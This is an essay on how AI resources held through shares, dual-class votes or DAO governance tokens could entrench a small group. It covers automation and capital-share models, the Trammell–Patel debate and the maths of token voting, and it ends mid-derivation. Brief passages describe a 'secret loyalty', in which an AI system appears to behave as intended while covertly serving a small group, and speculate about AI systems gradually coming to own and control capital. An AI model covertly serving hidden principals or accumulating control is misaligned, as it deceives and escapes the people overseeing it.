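# How control of AI resources through wealth or tokens could entrench a small group

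## What it means to control AI-run resources

AI-run resources are the computing power, models and AI agents that do work for someone, plus the money or property those agents earn or manage. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as booking freight or writing and testing software. People control these resources by owning shares in the companies that run them, paying to use them, holding digital tokens that carry votes, or having the passwords. If AI comes to do most of an economy's work, it will matter who decides what it does and whether everyone else can replace those people if they decide badly.

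Large projects have so far needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours' guide *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million today. Leaders had to convince those people that the work was at least acceptable. Someone who commands a workforce of AI agents has fewer people to convince. The worry is mostly about the future, since no company yet earns as much as 1% of world output, according to the same guide.

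### Four kinds of command

In the familiar kind of ownership, shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive, who decides which models the firm trains and who may use them. Under a dual-class structure, each of the founders' shares carries many more votes than an ordinary share, so outsiders can own most of a company and still be outvoted every time.

A customer can buy AI labour without holding any vote, and can direct the agents for as long as the funds last and the provider consents. This makes buying AI labour the most common kind of control, but also the weakest. Sometimes money isn't even enough to get the service. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panellist from an AI start-up said that the main cloud companies had favoured their established corporate clients when allocating chips.

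A governance token is a tradable digital unit that gives its holder votes over shared software and its funds. Holders might vote on which models a network runs, what it charges, or whom it pays. If the tokens trade on an open market, a newcomer can buy a large share of the votes without the existing members' approval.

Technical access is the least visible kind of control. A person with the right cryptographic key can move a fund's money, and a person with administrator rights can change a model's instructions or lock out its users, regardless of how shareholders or token holders have voted. In the extreme case, which 80,000 Hours calls a secret loyalty, an AI system appears to behave as intended while it advances the goals of one person or small group.

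One company can hold several kinds of control at once. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists computing power, cloud services, data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), software ecosystems and distribution as jointly controlled by a small number of firms. Different kinds of control can also belong to groups that disagree. If token holders vote to pay out a fund and the two people with the keys decline to sign, the key holders control the fund, at least until a court or new software overrides them.

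### Tokens, DAOs and the Gini coefficient

"Token" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A usage token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Providers meter and price AI use in usage tokens, but unlike governance tokens, these give the buyer no vote. From here on, "token" by itself means a governance token.

Governance tokens exist on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers hold in matching copies and extend by an agreed procedure, so no single operator can quietly rewrite them. A blockchain can also hold programs that run as written whenever someone triggers them. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in such programs, and token holders vote on changes, commonly with one vote per token. Staking means locking up tokens to gain votes, duties or rewards in a network. Some networks pay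 stakers in new tokens for checking the ledger. Delegation means lending one's votes to another person or program while keeping the tokens, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy.

Researchers often summarise how unevenly people hold tokens or wealth with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one holder has everything). For n holders with holdings x and an average holding of x̄, it is

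G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

that is, the average gap between any two holders, divided by twice the average holding. If one of ten holders has 91 tokens and the other nine have one each, G is 0.81. The measure has a blind spot that matters here. A network with five holders, each with a fifth of the tokens, has a Gini coefficient of 0, although five people run it and everyone else has no say. It compares the people in the count and leaves out the people who hold nothing, unless the researcher adds them.

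### Concentration and entrenchment

Concentration means that a small share of people hold a large share of wealth, votes or command at a given moment. It becomes entrenchment when those people can keep or change the rules in their favour, so that the concentration renews itself. Few people would mind the concentration of ownership in a start-up whose two founders hold every share, since a rival may ruin it next year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilisation, makes the same distinction. Concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

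The sociologist Paul Starr uses the word more broadly in *Entrenchment* (2019), to cover any change that opponents find hard to undo, including welcome ones. His example in *Democracy's Long Game*, an interview with DiMaggio, is Social Security, the American public pension scheme, which built up the support that now protects it. He contrasts ordinary politics, where the losing side can try again, with a politics of entrenchment, where the losers have good reason to think they may not recover for a very long time. Even entrenched arrangements can end. In 1860 Americans had more invested in slaves than in railroads and manufacturing combined, and abolition wiped out that investment, though it took a war.

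*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* offers a practical test for concentrated power, which is most troubling when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A rival product does not count as a choice of provider if nobody can realistically move to it.

### The suspected loop

Concentration is supposed to lead to entrenchment through a loop in which a small group earns income from its resources, uses that income to buy votes or influence, and then sets rules that protect its resources.

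The idea that wealth and political power reinforce each other is much older than AI. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, theorized that groups with power in practice try to change political institutions to secure legal power for the future. Institutions allocate legal power, while greater wealth typically brings power in practice. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, called the business version the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. He argued that the more market power a firm has, the better it can gain political power and the more it needs to, because it has more to lose to a hostile government.

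His worst case is the East India Company, which received a fifteen-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for getting its monopoly back. It lobbied and paid bribes each time the monopoly ran out, and kept the last part of it, the tea trade, until 1833.

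A hypothetical firm, Orrin, illustrates what would have to happen for AI to produce the same result. Orrin's AI agents do bookkeeping and contract work for other companies. Its founders own 12% of the shares, but each of their shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, so they hold 58% of the votes.

Orrin's agents earn money, which Orrin spends on chips, data and staff to get better agents and more customers. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) described this feedback early on. But the gains may not stay with Orrin. Rivals may copy the agents and push the price down towards cost, so that customers get most of the benefit. Or the business may go out of date, as in Zingales's example of Blockbuster, a video chain whose network of stores kept competitors out until people began to rent films over the internet. Orrin's suppliers may also take a large cut.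 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration at every layer with the same index and finds that it rises upstream from the models.

Next, the founders use their income to gain influence. They can buy voting tokens in a network that Orrin depends on, or pay for lobbyists and political campaigns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists both lobbying and campaign funding as channels of influence, along with outright corruption. The founders may not need to spend anything. The paper also notes that politicians may favour economically powerful groups simply to keep their own constituencies prosperous, and Zingales points to the unspoken promise of a future job, which is worth more from a firm that looks sure to survive. The claim at this step is that votes and influence can be bought legally, at a price Orrin can afford.

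Suppose Orrin wants a licensing rule for AI agents that its own compliance department already satisfies and a newcomer could not afford to meet. Orrin would still have to use its influence to get the rule adopted. Other rich firms may lobby against it, and voters or judges may object. Showing that Orrin has influence therefore doesn't show that it gets its rule, though evidence for the first claim is often passed off as evidence for the second.

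The last claim is that the rule, once in force, protects Orrin's position. It does so only if officials enforce it, customers cannot get their agents from abroad, and the next government finds it hard to repeal. The third condition requires Starr's barrier to reversal. Without one, Orrin's win is an ordinary political victory that the next government may undo.

If Orrin were a DAO that paid its stakers in new tokens, wealth and control would reinforce each other more directly, because each reward would also carry votes and the stakers would vote on the size of their own rewards. But unlike minority shareholders, outvoted token holders could copy the software and start again without the large holders, provided the value lay in the software and not in a data centre that somebody owns.

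Reformers can largely stop a loop by breaking one of its links, and American reformers targeted two. The Tillman Act of 1907 weakened the link between income and influence by barring corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates. The Clayton Act of 1914 and the New Deal laws that broke up banking combines and pyramids of holding companies targeted market power itself. Zingales credits these measures, and aggressive antitrust enforcement under Franklin Roosevelt, with making the American economy less concentrated in the second half of the twentieth century. Markets may also limit concentration to some extent without reform. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but it allows that continued commercial competition could give everyone access to ever smarter models, and that runaway progress at one company might fizzle out and let competitors catch up.

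### How seriously specialists take the risk

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest recent reading of expert opinion. It is a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own in the next round. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

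Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Under business as usual, this risk had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. The raters gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When the whole panel chose up to three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% picked it, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

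Mitigation helped less here than with other risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralization fell from 18% to 11%. The chance from competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. One panellist explained that "pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition". That is plausible, but the researchers deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

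The 18% covers more than the chance of entrenchment. The catastrophic level included "authoritarian lock-in", but it also included a financial loss above $100 billion, which a badly concentrated industry could cause without locking anybody in. The experts also feared different things. In written comments, one described the forced sale of promising start-ups, another a widening gap between the global north and south, and another AI fortunes pouring into land and pricing other people out. The estimate also looks only five years ahead, which is too short to show whether any entrenchment would be permanent.

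The usual cautions about expert surveys apply too, since the respondents were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues point out that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do, and that opinion on power centralization was among the more divided because there is no historical base rate. The survey is good evidence that specialists rank this risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but their views on whether the loop closes are hunches.

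### Which evidence bears on which link

Economic models address how resources become income. They can show under what conditions the gap between capital owners and everyone else would widen once machines replace labour, as the economist Philip Trammell and the writer Dwarkesh Patel argue it would. Ownership data show who those owners are, but neither the models nor the data show what the owners do with the money.

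Token networks offer unusually good evidence of how income turns into votes, because the ledger is public and anyone can see who voted and with how many tokens. In many DAOs, a few holders cast most of the votes. Mathematical models of staking can be used to predict whether such a lead should grow or shrink over time. States publish nothing so exact, so the evidence on them comes from political history and from research on lobbying and donations. Researchers also have to settle whether AI makes this record a poor guide by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have needed.

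Case reports are most useful for testing whether votes determine rules. A takeover attempt on a DAO shows whether a large holder with enough votes got the outcome they wanted and, if not, who stopped them. The hardest link to test is whether those rules then protect resources, because the effect takes years to see and AI firms and token networks are young. Trials of new voting rules, along with taxes, public funds and legal limits on who may command AI systems, show whether anyone can deliberately break the loop.

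## Economic models of wealth when machines do the work

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless heavy government redistribution or a large war reduces it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn better returns on their savings. Many economists replied that he had overlooked how accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. A worker gets a lot of use out of a first hammer and very little out of a third, because she has only two hands. As the wealthy accumulate machines, each extra machine earns less, while workers become scarce relative to machines and can charge more for their labor.

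Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, side with Piketty's critics about the past, but they think AI will stop falling returns from limiting how rich the owners of capital can get. They illustrate falling returns with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another one sells more water but slightly lowers the price for everybody. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less than they did at the start. Robots would differ from water if people kept finding valuable work for them, however many there were. Their owners could then keep accumulating robots and getting richer.

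### The capital share

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Concentrated ownership of something makes incomes unequal only if that thing generates a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, but this has very little effect on the distribution of income.

Whether the capital share rises as machines accumulate depends on how easily they replace workers. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

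Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20% more equipment per worker. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the capital share is

aKᵖ / (aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ)

More capital per worker raises capital's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1 (p is positive) and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1 (p is negative). At exactly 1, the share stays at a, regardless of how much people save.

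Set a to 1/3 and let capital per worker rise from 1 to 10:

| | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Capital share | 33% | 5% | 61% |
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Owners' income, per worker | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.81 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 33% | 0.7% | 18% |

With ten times as many machines, the owners earn a fifth of their previous income at the low elasticity and more than five times their previous income at the high one. Wages rise in both cases, by 104% and 72% respectively. Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls, and people who argue about AI and jobs often confuse a falling share with falling pay.

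There is strong evidence that scarce labour limits capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among countries with the same technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also put most of their effort into saving labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the bottleneck. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots were interchangeable, for example, a 1% improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers. But all of this evidence comes from economies in which machines needed people to build, run and repair them, so it cannot establish how easily capital will replace labour once machines no longer need people.

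### How Trammell and Patel get from automation to lasting inequality

They assume full automation, meaning that machines could supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People may still work, and may even earn a lot. But because robots can build and maintain other robots, a shortage of workers no longer makes the return on capital fall quickly as capital accumulates, and the capital share rises towards 1. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, notes that the labour share also falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough.

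The distribution of income then follows the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel originally gave 0.83 for wealth and changed it after the bank UBS took its report offline, so these figures are less precise than two decimal places suggest. If everyone held their wealth in one fund that owned all the capital in the world, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

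Inequality would probably rise further in practice, because people with little wealth tend to hold assets that would gain less from automation. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should do better, but the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Those figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for stock ownership, even if we understate inequality by assuming that everyone within each group owns the same amount.

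If everyone faced the same tax rate, had the same luck, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 for illustration. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They expect it to keep widening instead, partly because people save at different rates. The rich have historically saved more, but the argument requires only that some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason. When almost all income comes from investments, those people eventually become the richest, and capital accumulation no longer raises anyone else's wages to compensate.

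The other reason is access to the best investments. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel follow the usual explanation for this rise, that more of a modern firm's value lies in technology outsiders cannot easily assess. A small investor cannot check a start-up's secret method, and publishing the method would destroy its value. They acknowledge that AI might make such firms easier to value, or small savings easier to pool, so this part of the argument is fairly speculative.

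New founders also displace old fortunes today. A person with a good idea and no money can get rich because investors need her. If AI systems start and run the companies, investors own the systems that do the founder's work, and this source of turnover disappears.

An invented example shows how fast the gap could open. A patient group holds 10% of all wealth and saves 80% of its income, while everyone else saves 60%. All income comes from capital, and everyone earns 15% a year. The patient group's wealth grows by 12% a year and the rest's by 9%, so after t years the ratio of the two is

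(1/9) × (1.12/1.09)ᵗ

The ratio reaches 1, meaning that the group owns half of everything, after about 81 years. If AI raises the return to 75% and nobody changes their habits, wealth grows at 60% for the group and 45% for everyone else. With this faster growth alone, the group owns half after about 22 years.

Nobody in the example gets poorer, and the other people's wealth grows about a thousandfold over the 81 years. The slow version is also fragile, since anything that cut the growth of the patient group's wealth by about three percentage points a year would stop it, such as a tax, careless heirs or a run of bad investments. Trammell and Patel agree that heirs who squander fortunes have limited the size of dynasties in the past. They expect family trusts, and AI trustees that can commit to a policy more reliably than people can, to restrict what heirs can spend. A family that squandered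 its capital in a fully automated economy could never earn it back.

The same logic applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported equipment could make their workers much more productive. If labour no longer matters, each country's relative income will roughly reflect the capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only around 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

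### Does the labour share go to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that capital won't necessarily take everything just because machines can replace workers more easily. He says labour's share can vanish in only two ways. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital keeps growing without limit while workers still earn something. The first depends on the second more than he allows, because with perfect substitutes (p = 1 in the formula above) the wage stays the same, and labour's share disappears only if the number of machines keeps growing.

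Limitless growth requires investors to keep adding machines, which they will do only while the next machine earns more than their hurdle rate. That rate covers depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. He describes three scenarios. In the historical one, returns fall quickly, investment stops at some finite amount of capital, and capital's share of income stays around 30–40%. In a transitional one, machines replace workers easily and capital's share climbs to 50%, 60% or 70%, but returns still eventually drop to the hurdle rate. In the last, returns stay above the hurdle rate forever, so labour's share falls towards zero. He criticises Trammell and Patel for skipping the transitional scenario, where he argues the world would spend a long time even if it were heading for the last one.

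The table's high-elasticity case can produce either of the last two futures. With an elasticity of 2, the return on capital starts at 33% and falls towards a floor of 11%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 3%, investors need a return of 8%, so they keep adding capital indefinitely. If faster depreciation raises the required return to 15%, with the same technology, they stop at about 33 units of capital per worker, with the capital share at 74%.

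Albrecht's best point is that AI itself may raise depreciation. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. A chip might lose 5% of its value a year to physical wear and another 20–30% because newer chips do the job better. If total depreciation is 30% and investors want 3% for waiting, they need a return of 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, the next machine would have to return at least that much, however much capital already existed. Albrecht reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind reached much the same conclusion, that the zero-labour economy sits on a knife-edge. In a passage quoted in *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long blog post on the dispute, Krier also complains more broadly that forecasts like this one rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result, and that people lose sight of how fragile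 this makes them.

The obsolescence argument has a flaw, though. Next year's chip makes this year's obsolete because it does more work for the money, so progress raises both what capital can produce and how fast it loses value. Albrecht acknowledges that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. His 33% hurdle looks too high to clear mainly if machine productivity stays fixed. Chips can also hold their value longer than expected. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that Nvidia's H100, now an old chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago because better models make the same hardware more useful. One chip in a tight market is weak evidence about the next century, but it gives some reason to doubt a confident forecast of 30% depreciation a year.

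Zvi replies more bluntly that there is no point in asking how readily firms would switch between labour and capital, because Trammell and Patel ask what happens after capital has fully replaced labour. That is a fair defence of their premise, but Albrecht's question of how the economy reaches that point remains unanswered.

The difference between a capital share of 100% and one of 70% may matter less for concentration than either side suggests. Suppose 70% of income came from capital, people owned that capital as unevenly as Americans now own shares, and everyone received an equal wage from the remaining 30%. The income Gini would be 0.63, which matches the South African record. Albrecht's middle scenario would therefore still be very unequal, although newcomers would have a wage to save from, so fortunes would turn over more than they would with no wages.

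### Will people keep paying for people?

Another group of critics doubts that human work will lose its value. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, notes that 81% of the American population worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over the work, food became cheap, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson thinks people will keep wanting human company, art and performance because humans provide them. He argues that a theory of the future that allows for envy of other people's galaxies should also allow for the desire for other people.

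Trammell gives this objection a sharper form than its supporters do. Suppose what a person gets out of machine-made goods K and human services L is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

This person doesn't care much about human services, which can give her at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with up to 10 from machine-made goods. But the supply of machine-made goods can keep growing, while the supply of human time stays fixed. When she has one unit of each, 91% of her spending goes to machine-made goods. That share falls to 48% when she has five units of them and to about 1% when she has ten, because another unit is then worth almost nothing to her. A mild preference for human services can therefore keep the labour share high. Trammell concedes that standard growth models tend to miss this because they lump all goods together as "output".

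He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Many other things will stay scarce, such as beaches, historical artefacts and patented goods. Some machine-made goods will hold their value because people use them to compete with each other. An army or a marketing campaign is worth having if it is bigger than a rival's, so buyers may never have enough. Philanthropists who want to create as many happy minds as possible may never have enough capital either.

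Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would not go back to slow, bumpy travel by horse even if it were free, and concerts may lose their audiences to machine-made entertainment for the same reason.

Trammell's main reply is that inventors keep adding new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, people later bought cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, although the company could limit supply to the most profitable quantity. Rivals invented hundreds of new drinks rather than flooding the market with one, and together those drinks took most of the growth.

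Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks singers are the wrong example because the human part is often one task inside a larger job. A machine could fill in a doctor's insurance forms, for example, but patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, people bid real money for an art print. Those told it was the only copy offered far more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When told there would be 500 copies, people bid much less for the human-made print and the same amount for the AI print. People will pay extra for human involvement, but much of that premium seems to depend on a personal connection that mass production would spoil.

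Imas also notes that he and Trammell ask different questions. Imas asks how spending shifts between sectors in rich economies, while Trammell asks what happens in the limit as capital accumulates. Imas's test case, in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), is Starbucks, which sells one of the most standardised products in the economy and has automated more of the work of making it in recent years.

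Thompson's farm history is weaker evidence than it looks, because displaced farmhands moved into jobs that machines could not yet do, and the premise here is that the only such jobs left are those where the customer wants a human. Trammell adds that nothing has ever been fully automated if one counts the people further up the supply chain who built the machines. Even if the human-work objection is right, most workers may not benefit. If a few hundred famous entertainers collected the whole wage bill, even a high labour share would leave nearly everyone else dependent on capital.

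### Would today's owners remain the owners?

Zvi agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he disputes the premises they leave unstated. One is that humans will survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by far more capable minds. Another is that everyone will go on respecting private property, with no limit on how much one person may own. He finds it odd that an essay recommending heavy taxes on wealth would assume such respect for the property of people who might own galaxies. Thompson also finds it strange to think that AI would gain such powers and stay under the property law of 2025.

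A reader's comment beneath Trammell and Patel's essay describes how people might lose ownership of capital without any confiscation. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital that no index fund covers yet, and AI systems would understand them sooner than people. If AI systems can own property, they make the best investments and gradually come to own everything. Some writers, however, want to let AI systems own property to give them a stake in the legal system that also protects human owners. Zvi doubts that this would protect people, since powerful groups have often expropriated wealthy groups that lacked power while keeping their own property rights intact.

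Trammell and Patel can fairly answer that they set out to explore what follows if capital drives growth and people still own it. The claim that "approximately everything will belong to the heirs of today's rich" then holds only if those conditions are met, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. The collapse of property would not bring equality either. Zvi expects that whoever then had practical control, most likely the AIs and possibly a small group of humans, would decide who got what.

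The blogger L Rudolf L reached a similarly static future by a different route in an earlier essay, *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which Scott Alexander summarises and answers in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI takes over all labour, including founding companies, so people can no longer work their way up. Owners of AI shares may pull far ahead in a scramble just before the transition. After that, everyone has about equally good AI investment advice and earns about the same return, so a group with 10% of the wealth still has 10% a century later. States would also lose one of their reasons to look after their citizens, because national strength would no longer depend on an educated workforce. Even the best case would resemble a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, living off AI as Norway lives off oil.

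In L Rudolf L's account, owners keep their lead because everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, while in Trammell and Patel's, patient savers extend their lead because their wealth grows faster than other people's. Both mechanisms produce lasting concentration without the owners changing any rules. That concentration would become entrenchment only if the owners could also block the taxes or laws that might undo it.

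Alexander offers eight reasons for doubt, some much stronger than others. The one he finds "pretty likely" is government intervention. Voters who accept billionaires in exchange for growth may feel differently about immortal plutocrats who contribute nothing. Large families could divide fortunes, especially with artificial wombs and robot nannies, but he expects enough of the rich to keep theirs intact. His more exotic suggestions, including separate planets for the rich and virtual worlds for everyone else, would make inequality easier to live with but leave ownership just as concentrated.

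Alexander also points out a problem with the idea that shares of wealth would stay fixed. If investments returned a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, a person who saved half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would still have $50,000. Small differences in saving would quickly make some ordinary people far richer than others, and people born before the boom would be far richer than those born after it. This supports Trammell and Patel's version over L Rudolf L's, because equal returns keep shares fixed only if people also save at the same rate.

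### What the figures can settle

None of this has shown up clearly in national accounts. Capital has historically taken between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries, a stability that Keynes called surprising as early as 1939. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has recently reached as much as 44% in American business outside farming. In the June conversation, Imas put the labour share at over 60% and described a dispute about whether it has fallen. Statisticians have changed how they classify income over the past few decades, and one study that held the accounting constant found no decline. Even if the labour share has fallen, that alone would not show that AI was the cause.

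So far, computing has lost value as it has become more abundant, which limits how much its owners gain by adding more. The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, yet Patel cites work by the Stanford economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell offers a gloomy version of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper chips, in which the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months. If rents for old chips keep rising even as many new ones become available, that would suggest the pattern is changing.

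Trammell cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer, which found that the two forces most likely to protect workers were both present in recent American history. Capital goods had become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer people spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive products. The labour share in his data fell anyway, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

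Economic forecasts deserve modest trust here. Imas recalls that David Ricardo predicted around 1820 that machines would take the jobs of his day. They did, yet the share of working-age Americans with a job in 2026 is higher than at any time except 2000. Ricardo did not foresee where people would spend the money they saved on cheap goods. Economists still lack good measurements of how much customers would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of service, and they cannot measure demand for goods that do not exist yet.

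Models can still show that inequality keeps growing if machines can replace people throughout production, returns stay above what investors require, some owners save more than others, and the law continues to protect owners' property. But no model in this debate determines whether the law will do so. Imas said that neither his models nor Trammell's include politics, so they cannot predict whether owners would use their income to fight the taxes that Trammell and Patel recommend.

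According to Trammell, the change to watch for is the first product made without human labour at any stage of its supply chain. American computers and electronics are a long way from that. Capital's share of their value has held steady at about 50%, counting the work that went into the parts and the machines that made them.

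## Mathematical models of voting weight and staking

The economic models leave out politics, but a token network's political rules are written in software, so anyone can calculate how much control a given holding provides and whether that holding can be expected to grow. The results depend on how many other people vote and how their votes split, who receives new tokens, and whether voters must own the tokens they vote with.

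### Turnout and quorums

Suppose a holder with a share s of all the tokens wants to pass a proposal that every other voter opposes. If a fraction T of the remaining tokens votes, the opposition has T(1 − s) of the total. The holder wins a simple majority when

s > T(1 − s), which is the same as s > T/(1 + T)

If everyone votes, the holder needs more than half of the tokens. If the owners of only 10% of the other tokens vote, the holder needs about 9.1% of all tokens, and at 5% turnout about 4.8%. If a quarter of the other votes go the holder's way, about 4.8% is enough even at 10% turnout.

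Low turnout is common in DAOs because reading a proposal takes time, and somebody with $200 of tokens will almost never change the result. But turnout can rise when a proposal is alarming. If holders of 40% of the other tokens vote against it, the large holder needs 28.6% of all tokens to pass it. The 9.1% figure therefore applies mostly to votes that opponents don't notice, or don't understand until it is too late.

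Many DAOs set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a result to count, and its effect depends on which votes count towards it. Suppose the quorum is 20% of all tokens and includes votes on both sides. A holder with 15% of the tokens votes for a proposal, and 10% of the remaining tokens, or 8.5% of the total, are used to vote against it. Turnout is 23.5%, so the vote is valid and the holder wins. If the opponents had not voted, the proposal would have failed because turnout would have been below the quorum. A quorum that counts only votes in favour prevents this, because the holder then needs at least 20% however few people vote against the proposal.

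A high quorum also gives large holders a veto. If the other voters rarely reach 20% by themselves, a large holder can block any change by not voting. That may be all she wants if the existing rules suit her.

### Votes and power

A holder's share of the votes can differ a lot from her share of the power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a voter makes the difference. A voter is critical to a group if it has enough votes to pass a proposal with her but not without her. Her index is the number of groups to which she is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

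Suppose Ana has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Cy has 1, and a proposal needs 51.

| Group voting yes | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 99 | Ana, Ben |
| Ana and Cy | 51 | Ana, Cy |
| All three | 100 | Ana |

Ana accounts for three of the five cases in which a voter is critical, so she has 60% of the power. Ben and Cy have 20% each. Ben's extra 48 votes give him no more power than Cy, because he can't win without Ana and she can always win with Cy instead. If Ana sells one vote to Cy, any two of the three can pass a proposal and each has a third of the power. If she instead buys one from Ben, she has all the power.

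A large holder among many small ones can have even more influence. In a simple example with one vote per token, one person holds 100 of 1,000 tokens, and 900 people hold one each and vote by coin toss. The small voters split evenly enough for the large holder to decide about 99.9% of votes, while each small voter decides roughly one in 10,000. The large holder has 100 times as many tokens as any small voter and about 10,000 times the influence.

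The Banzhaf index treats every possible group of voters as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. It therefore describes what the rules allow but is a poor guide to who will actually side with whom. If the 900 agree with each other, her 100 votes cannot change the result. The index exaggerates a large holder's power where small holders share an interest and can organise around it.

### Does staking make the rich richer?

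Many blockchains use proof of stake, a lottery to choose who adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger. Each holder's chance of winning equals her share of the staked tokens, and the winner receives new tokens. Critics have long argued that this must make the rich richer, since a large holder wins more often and each win improves her odds.

Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, show that this is wrong on average if everybody stakes. Suppose a holder has n of the N tokens, a share of π = n/N, and the next winner gets R new ones. She wins with probability π and then has n + R tokens. Otherwise she still has n. The total rises to N + R either way, so her expected share is

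[π(n + R) + (1 − π)n] / (N + R) = (n + πR) / (N + R) = π

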